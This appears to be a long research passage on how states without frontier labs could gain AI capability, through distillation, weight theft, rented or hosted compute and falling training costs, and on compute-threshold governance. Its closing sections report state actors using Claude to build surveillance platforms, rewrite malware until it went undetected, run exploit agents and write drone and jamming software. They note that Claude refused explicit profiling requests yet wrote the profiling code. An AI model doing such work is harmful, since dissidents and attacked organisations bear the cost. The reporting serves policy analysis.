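Even if the accusations are true, distillation would have replaced only part of the work. If an average exchange contains 2,000 tokens, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 15 trillion that a large model might read in training. Those tokens are far more useful than ordinary web text, because they show a strong model solving the problems the developer cares about. But they can't replace pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made the same distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects measures against distillation to slow the smaller updates between flagship releases, and limits on computing power to slow the flagships.

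An outsider state could skip pretraining by starting from an open-weight model and distilling a stronger one into it, which might take months. The result could come close to the stronger model on the tasks the state chose, but would probably be worse on others. This route would also make the state more dependent on frontier developers than any other, because it requires continuing access to their latest models. Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Another source said that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use.

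### Stealing weights

Stealing a model's weights is the only way a state without a frontier laboratory could obtain a model equal to the best in the world, and the two would be equal only until the developer finished its next model. The state would need enough chips to run the stolen model and engineers who could get it working, but no training cluster or training data. Copying 1.4 terabytes of weights at one gigabit per second takes about three hours, and Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights because they can be copied so quickly. Gaining access to the weights could take an intelligence service months or years.

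Model weights have leaked before. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. In early 2024 a customer's employee leaked an older model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak. Both leaks came from people who had legitimate access, and neither model was the best of its time.

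Other thefts have targeted the knowledge needed to build AI. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. That October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of trade secrets related to Google's AI technology, under a law it had never before used against Chinese entities. China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations and attributed Chinese companies' progress to sustained investment in research, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). A week later the ministry proposed its own penalties for foreigners who steal Chinese trade secrets. None of these cases shows a government running a stolen frontier model, though a government that had one would have strong reason to hide it.

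Among states without a frontier laboratory, theft of model weights seems most plausible for North Korea. The FBI blamed its hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. But that is limited evidence that they could steal weights, because an exchange must let customers move money in and out, while a laboratory has little reason to let its weights leave its premises.

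### Renting chips abroad

A state that can't import the chips it needs to train a large model might rent them in a foreign data centre. It sends its program and data there, trains the model, and downloads the finished weights. For years, American export controls largely didn't cover this, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, had advised that selling computing power didn't count as exporting a chip (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

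Moonshot released three major models between July 2025 and July 2026 by training on rented chips, mostly overseas. But in November 2026 the United States announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its chip controls (BIS, 2026). According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and doesn't think chips in China could make up for the loss.

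The rule applies to data centres that supply more than roughly 750 H100s' worth of computing to companies headquartered in any of 22 countries. These include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Training the 100-billion-parameter model from the start of this report on 750 H100s would take almost a year, but training a smaller model would still be practical. India's EKA-1 has 26 billion parameters and 7.5 trillion tokens of training data. By the formula, training it takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP if every parameter is used for every token, so 750 H100s could do it in about 45 days.

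France, India, Japan and South Korea are not on the list and can rent as much computing power as they can afford, though they may struggle to find it. TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* cites an Oxford study which found that only 32 countries host specialised AI data centres and that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of them. The column's writer works for a company that sells computing power and has an interest in the shortage, but these figures come from the study. A customer also has little privacy about who it is and how much it uses, and the provider can end the contract.

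### Hosting foreign data centres and laboratories

A state with money, land and spare electricity can get AI chips onto its territory by letting a foreign company own them. In May 2025 Donald Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Emirati project, Stargate UAE, involves OpenAI and other American companies and is planned as a one-gigawatt cluster, beginning with 200 megawatts.

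A state that hosts a foreign company's data centre gains jobs, a local source of computing power and some influence over the company. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that the host government could use local law to compel a company to disclose data or change its operations, and could exploit American dependence on the site during a crisis. The company would find this pressure hard to resist because moving a data centre is slow and expensive.

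A host government could gain a large cluster at once by seizing the data centre. If the first 200 megawatts powered H100s, the site would hold about 130,000 of them, enough to train the 100-billion-parameter example in about two days. The government would still need engineers and spare parts to keep the chips running, and it could expect no further shipments. The company might also have kept its most valuable weights elsewhere. The Emirates have much more to gain by staying on good terms with the United States, since most chips going there need an American licence unless only preapproved companies are involved, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

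States that host data centres also risk having them attacked. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, and Iranian state media said the one in Bahrain was targeted because it supported American military and intelligence work. A large data centre is hard to hide, and an attacker can shut it down by destroying its cooling or transformers, even if the chips are undamaged.

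Hosting a whole laboratory would give a state more, because the researchers would come too. If the laboratory also brought its model weights, the host might have a working programme within months. But the host would have to trust people who had already left one country because they disliked its rules.

### Why so few countries can make the chips

A state that made its own chips would escape most of these dependencies, but this step is the hardest to copy because advanced chips require several industries, each with very few companies. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them in only a couple of plants. TSMC prints the finest patterns with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make. The chips also need stacks of very fast memory, which come mainly from SK Hynix and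 Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

ASML's machines use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A laser strikes about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns each one into a plasma that emits this light. Ordinary lenses would absorb the light, so the machine steers it with some of the smoothest mirrors ever made. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell one of these machines to China.

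Having the machines wouldn't be enough. AI chips are unusually large, and a single flaw can ruin one. If flaws fall at random, the share of chips without any is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of flaws per unit of area. An H100 covers 8.14 square centimetres, and a standard silicon wafer has room for about sixty. With 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, 44% of the chips come out perfect, or about 26 per wafer. With 0.5 flaws, the figure falls to under 2%, or one chip per wafer. Manufacturers rescue many flawed chips by switching off the damaged parts, but the formula shows why a newcomer with equipment almost as good could still produce hardly anything. Companies bring D down through years of practice on the same production line.

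China has tried harder than anyone to build the whole supply chain at home. Its industry still struggles to supply enough chips for training, Paul Triolo told VOA, although Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with the Chinese company Huawei on systems that use its processors. He thinks it will be clear in 2027 whether those systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. A state with a much smaller electronics industry can expect to take far longer.

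A state could avoid the hardest part, manufacturing, by designing a chip and paying TSMC to make it, but the United States has restricted this too. Under the November rule, manufacturers need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the United States has approved or authorised the designer. Designers from Israel and many other countries can't qualify as "authorised", according to Holland & Knight, so those without individual approval face immediate disruption.

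### Where the outsider states stand

France is the strongest example of a country that has built a serious AI developer without hosting a frontier laboratory. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Its Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters. Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200s, which compute as fast as H100s but have more memory. That is about as many chips as Korea shared among three teams. ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025, which gives Mistral a European backer but doesn't reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

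The Gulf states have plenty of money and electricity but relatively few AI researchers. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The US government could also refuse such sales.

India had assembled more than 45,000 AI chips in a shared national pool by June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). If they were all H100s in one cluster, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in under a week. In practice, several companies supply the chips and hundreds of projects share them, so India's new models are small. EKA-1 is the largest of three models the government unveiled in 2026. The developer of the other two trained them on Google's chips through Google's cloud service.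 A minister told parliament that the pool relies on foreign chips. The government wants to reduce that dependence over time and has approved twelve semiconductor projects.

South Korea and Japan also import Nvidia chips, but Nvidia depends on both countries. Korean companies make most of the memory in its products, and Japanese companies supply a large share of the chemicals and equipment that chip plants use. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and Korean companies. Japan's main public AI supercomputer has only about 6,000 Nvidia H200 chips, but the government is spending heavily on Rapidus, a new company that hopes to mass-produce advanced chips from 2027.

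Russia, Iran and North Korea can't buy Nvidia's best chips openly. Russia still has a large programme. State-controlled Sberbank released GigaChat 3 Ultra, a model with 702 billion parameters, in November 2025 and says it trained the model from scratch. Distillation may also be helping Russian developers, according to Tom's Hardware. Iranian developers have adapted foreign open-weight models to Persian. Any of the three countries could run a downloaded model on a few dozen chips, but a large training run would need thousands.

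| State | Chips or data-centre power | Notable domestic model | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral planned 18,000 Nvidia chips at one site (2025); national total unknown | Mistral Large 3 (2025) | Nvidia |
| UAE | Up to 35,000 new Nvidia chips approved for G42 (2025); 1 gigawatt planned at Stargate UAE | K2 Think (2025), built on Qwen | US licences, American partners |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 new Nvidia chips approved for Humain (2025) | ALLaM | US licences |
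| India | Over 45,000 in the national pool (2026) | EKA-1 (2026) | Imported chips, foreign cloud companies |
| South Korea | Over 260,000 promised by Nvidia (2025) | Four contest models (July 2026) | Nvidia |
| Japan | About 6,000 in the main public AI supercomputer; national total unknown | PLaMo, from Preferred Networks | Nvidia |
| Russia | Unknown | GigaChat 3 Ultra (2025) | Foreign chips despite sanctions |
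| Iran | Unknown | Dorna (2024), built on Meta's Llama 3 | Foreign open-weight models and chips |
| North Korea | Unknown | Unknown | Foreign chips despite sanctions |

Approved, planned and promised chips may not have arrived, so the table can't rank these countries by what they could train today.

### What China offers

In June 2026 Anthropic temporarily restricted access to its most powerful models to comply with a US Commerce Department order. Askal, the Israeli official, concluded that his country couldn't count on either the United States or China for lasting access. Other governments may decide that China is the safer supplier because Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

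In his Shanghai speech, Xi Jinping offered to help developing countries build up their AI capabilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He also proposed an open-source community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS members, according to The Daily Jagran. BRICS includes Russia and Iran, which the new American rule cuts off from large amounts of rented computing, as well as India and the United Arab Emirates, which the rule doesn't cut off.

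Model weights are easy to share, since one more download costs Moonshot or Alibaba almost nothing. A cloud platform is harder to provide because it needs chips, and China's own developers can't use the chips it sets aside for partners. While China is short of chips, a BRICS cloud seems more likely to run existing models for its members than to let one of them train a model that rivals those at the frontier.

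## How quickly do capable systems become cheap to build?

A state that can't afford to train a model today may be able to train an equally good one in a few years, because chips get cheaper and developers learn to train with less compute. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

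*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) collects these examples and builds a simple model around them. In the model, cheaper training is a mixed benefit for an outsider state, because training also becomes cheaper for everyone ahead of it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

A developer invests i dollars. A function f_h, which depends on hardware prices, turns the money into compute. Another function, f_a, which depends on training methods, turns the compute into performance:

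p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance, p, is a directly measurable quantity, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. The model's practical abilities, such as writing working code, generally improve with p, but sometimes in sudden jumps.

Both functions increase with their inputs, and the output from a given input also grows over time. The performance p that a fixed investment i can buy therefore rises every year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. The investment needed to reach a fixed level of performance also falls every year, which they call the access effect.

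Pilz and colleagues leave the shape of the curve open. A common simplification is that performance rises with the logarithm of compute:

p = k × ln(A × H × i)

Here H is the number of operations a dollar buys, A is algorithmic efficiency (how much performance a given amount of compute yields), and k is a constant. If A triples, every developer's performance rises by k × ln 3, whatever its budget. A leader that spends 100 times as much as an outsider state stays ahead by k × ln 100 while neither changes its budget. But the state reaches each level of performance a fixed time after the leader does. If A triples and H grows by 30% each year, the delay is ln 100 / ln 3.9, or 3.4 years.

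The state can fully catch up with richer developers only where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly do better than a poorer one. But when models compete directly, as in financial trading, a slightly better one can take most of the profit.

### Estimates from 3× to 60× a year

The most widely cited estimate of algorithmic progress is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which examined how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted two standard collections of text. The paper started from a known relationship between a model's prediction error, its number of parameters and the amount of its training data. It then let the "effective" numbers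 of parameters and training tokens grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a newer model is treated as if it were larger and had been trained on more text than it was. In the version that fitted the data best, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year.

That figure is much less certain than its popularity suggests. In the published version of the paper, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months for the halving time, which corresponds to 1.5× to 64× a year.

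A later study with the same lead author arrived at 6×. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and placed 179 models on it. To separate better methods from bigger training runs, they needed to know how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. They took this from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes of each generation with the same recipe. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among frontier models, the part of capability that compute couldn't explain rose by 0.297 a year, so the saving is

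e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6× a year

The 0.168 is the weak point, because a small change in it changes the result a lot. Using only Llama 2 gives 4× a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The full range is 1× to 50×.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest estimate and the simplest method. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it tracks the smallest amount of compute used to reach that score and draws a line through the records from 2023 to 2025. The median line falls 16× a year. An average weighted toward the lines the author trusted falls 57× a year, which the title rounds up. Individual lines range from 2× to about 30,000× a year. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3, which a Claude model trained with far less compute matched about a week later. A week is too short for the drop to reflect a tenfold improvement in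 training methods.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 3× figure covers only pretraining, while MIRI's also includes gains from the later training that teaches models to reason through problems. The 6× study left out distilled models where it could identify them. MIRI kept them, because a developer that is catching up will learn from existing models if it can. Distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the original's training compute.

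The speed of catching up is the right measure for an outsider state. But the fastest rates partly reflect access to stronger models' answers, and the leading American developers are trying to cut off that access. MIRI's method can also exaggerate the speed. It picks the model that used the least compute at each capability level, which favors models whose compute has been underestimated, and newer models may score well because their developers trained them for the tests.

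A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the result depended heavily on two models known for using a great deal of compute, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×. The author forecast that a particular DeepSeek model could be matched a year after its release with a twentieth of its original compute, and the critic forecast about a thirteenth, so they disagreed much less than their argument had suggested.

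Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 3× and the 6× studies, has also raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses a rate of about 10× a year when all training is counted, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2× and 50×. Some other estimates remain low. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about 4× from Dario Amodei and an estimate of about 3× based on falling prices for open models. A figure near 10× seems most reasonable for a state that can learn from existing models, and a lower one for a state that can't.

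### How long until a smaller budget is enough?

If the compute needed for some capability falls by a constant factor every year, the time it takes to fall by a given ratio is

t = ln(ratio) / ln(yearly factor)

Suppose a capability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, and a state can manage 10^24. On 1,000 H100s, the number each team in South Korea's contest had, the larger training run would take 40 years and cost about $1 billion at $3 per chip per hour. The smaller run would take about a month and cost about $2 million. If the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, the state has to wait ln 500 / ln 3, or 5.7 years, for the 500-fold reduction it needs.

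Cheaper hardware shortens the wait for a state limited by money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves by about 1.3× a year, while Pilz and colleagues say it doubles roughly every two years, or about 1.4× a year. The last column below multiplies the lower figure by each rate of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until the cost falls 500-fold |
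|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| 6× | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 10× | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 16× | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 60× | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Hardware improvements lower the cost of building capable systems much less than better methods do. At 1.3× a year, they would take 24 years to cut the cost 500-fold on their own. They also don't affect whether a training run stays under a treaty limit expressed in FLOP, since a cheaper chip doesn't reduce the number of operations in the run. A state that buys smuggled chips at a markup may not get the full savings.

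Across Ho's 80% range of 2× to 50×, the wait varies from 9 years to 1.6. The formula also assumes the rate stays constant, and the faster estimates are based on only about two years of data. Progress could speed up if AI systems take over much of the research. Ho thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent an explosive acceleration, though he doesn't rule one out.

### Do small developers get the same savings?

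All these estimates treat efficiency as one number that applies to training runs of every size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that efficiency gains vary with size. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, removed its improvements, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested accounted for less than another factor of 10, which leaves well over 99% of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained at that scale.

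They argue that most of the remainder comes from the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the previous design, the LSTM, grows with the size of the training run. In their experiments, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 training runs, they can account for a 3,360× efficiency gain. They attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between parameters and training data.

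They extrapolate a long way, from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP up to 10^23, and their largest model had 29 million parameters. They also did no experiments of their own on better data, which Ho thinks may explain much of the progress.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more compute. This disadvantages a university laboratory more than a government. A state that can carry out a training run of 10^24 FLOP is already beyond the scale to which they extrapolate, so it would receive most of the gains they describe. Their results matter more for training runs below 10^24 FLOP. If savings shrink as runs get smaller, the compute needed for a given capability may fall quickly from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 10^24, but take much longer to fall from there to an amount a private individual could afford.

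### What makes catching up more expensive

While old capabilities get cheaper, the newest ones have been getting more expensive. OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on training GPT-4, more than twenty times the figure for GPT-3 three years earlier. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1× a year. An outsider state with a fixed stock of chips has to wait for better methods to make up for that growth. If methods improve 3× a year, the state falls another 1.3 years behind (ln 4.1 / ln 3) for every year that the frontier advances. If they improve 60× a year, it falls only about four months further behind.

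The price of a training run also leaves out the cost of using the model. Many recent models get better results by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes more compute per question. MIRI's calculation doesn't include this extra compute. In one of its examples, two of Alibaba's Qwen models were released about seven and a half months apart, and the newer one scored higher with a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model costs more to run, because it writes many more tokens at a similar price per token. This may not hold a state back for long, because the cost of getting a given benchmark result has been falling by 5× to 10× a year.

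The cost of the final training run also excludes the experiments that came before it. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says that many ideas work at small scale but fail at large scale, so a developer has to pay for large tests before it knows which ones to keep. A state that copies a published method avoids much of this expense, but the leading developers publish less than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and methods in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, advances at the leading companies now spread mostly through leaks, employees who change jobs, and independent discovery.

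Good data has become expensive too. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and related costs, including the simulated tasks they train their models on. If better data rather than better algorithms explains most of the fall in compute requirements, the estimates above partly reflect companies spending money on data to spend less on chips. A state that cut its spending on chips without also paying for better data would then end up with a weaker model.

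### How much compute does it take to invent better methods?

A state could also look for algorithmic improvements itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute the original researchers used to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two strong open-weight models. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could now perform in just over a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, though some needed a brief test on many chips at once.

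Researchers with only eight H100s could have made about half of the innovations, and so could researchers limited to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone wouldn't slow algorithmic progress much. He also thinks American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which already have enough chips for this kind of research.

There are good reasons to be more cautious. Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported when they introduced an idea, which leaves out failed attempts, the earlier work they built on, and many later tests on large models. He couldn't include the secret methods of closed developers, and he left out everything after pretraining. Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a few innovations account for most of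 the gains, and the most important one took little compute to invent but helps mainly in large training runs. However, researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully, so the amounts used in the reported experiments may exceed what was needed.

Innovation is also becoming more expensive. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount used grew by about 2.5× a year, far faster than the amount a dollar buys. If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. South Korea could afford that, but many smaller countries would struggle to.

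### Could governments lose the ability to restrain AI?

Falling compute requirements threaten any agreement that relies on monitoring large training runs. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that decide later to restrain AI will still be able to. He works at MIRI and builds on its draft agreement. Under that agreement, states would enforce a compute threshold, move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that undermines the threshold and let each other verify compliance.

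The plan is to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, because controlling them afterwards is much harder. A model that took 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few. Training also leaves copies of the model's weights on many machines, so a developer that deletes a model can't prove that every copy is gone. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, help somebody build another model that could, or do either after being modified.

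He lists fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint. Governments might lose track of the chips, the threshold might stop working, somebody might train or release a dangerous model, or politics might turn against restraint. He considers five of these almost impossible to reverse: more efficient methods, new kinds of AI that need far less compute, the training of a dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can keep itself running without human help. The dangers also make each other worse. For example, a hidden cluster that is too small to matter today could matter later as methods improve.

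The threshold is the part of Barnett's argument that depends most on how fast methods improve. To keep banning the same capability, governments would have to cut the threshold tenfold every 25 months if methods improved 3× a year, every 15 months at 6×, and every 7 months at 60×. Diplomats might manage the slowest of these schedules, but it is hard to imagine them managing the fastest. Barnett also thinks governments would probably need to restrict research to hold AI back for more than a few months. This is persuasive at 60×, but less so at 3×, because the compute requirement would then fall by less than half in six months.

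His extreme case, in which a single consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model, also depends on how fast the required compute falls. An H100, which is far more powerful than most consumer chips, can perform about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A capability that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today would take only that much in 2.6 years if the requirement fell 60× a year, or in 9.6 years if it fell 3× a year. It would take longer if efficiency gains are smaller at small scales.

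Most of the other dangers would remain even if methods stopped improving. Smuggled chips would still be hard to find, nobody could recall a dangerous model once its weights were public, and a country that depended on AI would still resist giving it up. So the 3× estimate, if correct, is a reason to doubt Barnett's urgency about the threshold, but not his concern about chips or released models.

Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will turn out to be dangerous. Nobody can use the formula to calculate a deadline without knowing how much compute a dangerous model would take. He recommends acting early by tracking chips, keeping chip production in few places, requiring developers to report what their models can do, and designing chips that let inspectors check how owners use them.

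Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations securely would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. Even at the slow estimate of a 3× reduction a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 420-fold in the shorter period and 6,600-fold in the longer one. A threshold that governments chose at the start would therefore be badly out of date before these chips could help enforce it.

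## What harm could a state do with systems behind the frontier?

A state that waits for training to get cheaper, or downloads what others release, will have systems months or years behind the best. The delay hardly matters for fixed-level dangers, which require only a certain level of capability. A model that can turn a dissident's phone records into a dossier remains good enough however much the best models improve, because the dissident has no rival model to beat. Other harms are relative dangers, which require superiority over an opponent. For example, software that decides which radars to jam is of little use if the enemy's software retunes the radars faster than it can follow.

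Each year, the access effect gives more states the capability for harms that require a fixed level of performance, while the performance effect raises the level needed for harms that depend on being ahead of an opponent. But a state only needs to be ahead of the opponent it faces. A country two years behind OpenAI may be well ahead of the neighbour it wants to attack, unless an ally lends the neighbour something better. Many harms also combine the two dangers. For example, breaking into a network that nobody maintains takes a fixed level of skill, but the skill needed to break into a well-defended one depends on how good its defenders are.

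### Surveillance

Surveillance is the best-documented fixed-level harm. In September 2026 Anthropic described a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build Lakana 360, a platform for the state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by their voices when they change SIM cards, and writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the dossier tool. With a Claude subscription, one person did work that would otherwise have taken an engineering department. The finished platform runs local models on the service's own premises, so banning the consultant's account didn't affect it.

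In Iran, two security units used 16 Claude accounts. One unit built a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and harvested people's identities from social networks. The other analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but often wrote the software to do it. In China, a religious affairs intelligence unit shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Another Chinese operator, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to write in Syrian dialect to potential informants on Uyghur fighters and to translate their replies as they arrived.

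Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The spying cases in the article all involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which rank below Anthropic's most powerful models. A state that could only get last year's models would lose little of its ability to spy, since the people it watches can't protect themselves by buying a better model.

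### Breaking into networks

In 2025 a group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state used several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. *Гибридный заход* (CNews, 2026) reports that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. But the group breached only a small number of its targets, according to *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025).

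By 2026, Russian spies had automated more of their routine work. Anthropic links one set of Claude users to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. When security software recognised the malware, the group's AI agents rewrote and rebuilt it until nothing detected it. Other agents registered domains, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

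In another case, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in network security products. One workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

Google's researchers found a system that needed even less supervision, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The system, exploit_agent, compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update to identify the flaw that was fixed, then writes and launches an attack. Comments in its configuration file were in Russian, which doesn't prove that a government was involved. Google also found a China-linked group building its own attack framework, probably for espionage. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, a freely available framework of this type, against government,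 defence and energy organisations since at least August.

Google says the mechanics of these intrusions haven't changed, only their speed and scale. But speed alone can decide who gets attacked. Suppose an attacker needs a days to turn a published update into a working attack, and the target needs b days to install the update. The target is then exposed for

b − a days, or not at all if a is larger than b

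Attackers can study a software update to find the flaw it fixes, then attack systems that haven't installed it. If AI cuts the time they need to develop an attack from seven days to nearly zero, a ministry that takes 30 days to update its systems would be exposed for about 30 days instead of 23. A bank that takes five days would be exposed for about five days instead of not at all. The attacker doesn't need the world's best model for this, only one that can develop the attack before the target installs the update.

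### Propaganda and weapons

Governments have used AI to produce propaganda cheaply, but have had less success getting people to read it. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write daily material for a radio station. He also used it to score the station's staff against political criteria and recommend whom to fire. Anthropic ties him to a former Wagner Group propaganda branch that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to control. Another user, whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council.

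Anthropic rated eight influence operations on a six-step scale of reach, and seven scored three or lower. The Central African operation scored four because it aired on FM radio, which does not depend on AI. A better model would write better posts, but the main problem for these operations was the lack of an audience.

One company's refusals don't stop a determined government. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a person connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and that ChatGPT declined. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that a Chinese influence operator the company investigated had used more than one AI model.

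The weapons cases are fewer, and the work in them is less complete. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket steered by a phone-class flight computer. One copy of Claude wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The cell fired a rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. The Houthi movement controls much of northern Yemen, but Anthropic doesn't attribute the cell to it.

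A group of Russian freelancers, who claimed to have defence ministry funding, designed a swarm of attack drones. A small language model on board could select targets, including people, and order detonation without human approval. The freelancers tested the software in simulation and on real circuit boards, but there is no evidence that they flew it in combat.

A Chinese user with apparent links to the army's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to write roughly 16 software modules that rank an enemy's radars and missile batteries and assign aircraft to jam them. Midway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The danger here is mostly relative, because the plans work only to the extent that Taiwan fails to adapt to them. Hitting a stationary building with a guided rocket is closer to a fixed-level danger.

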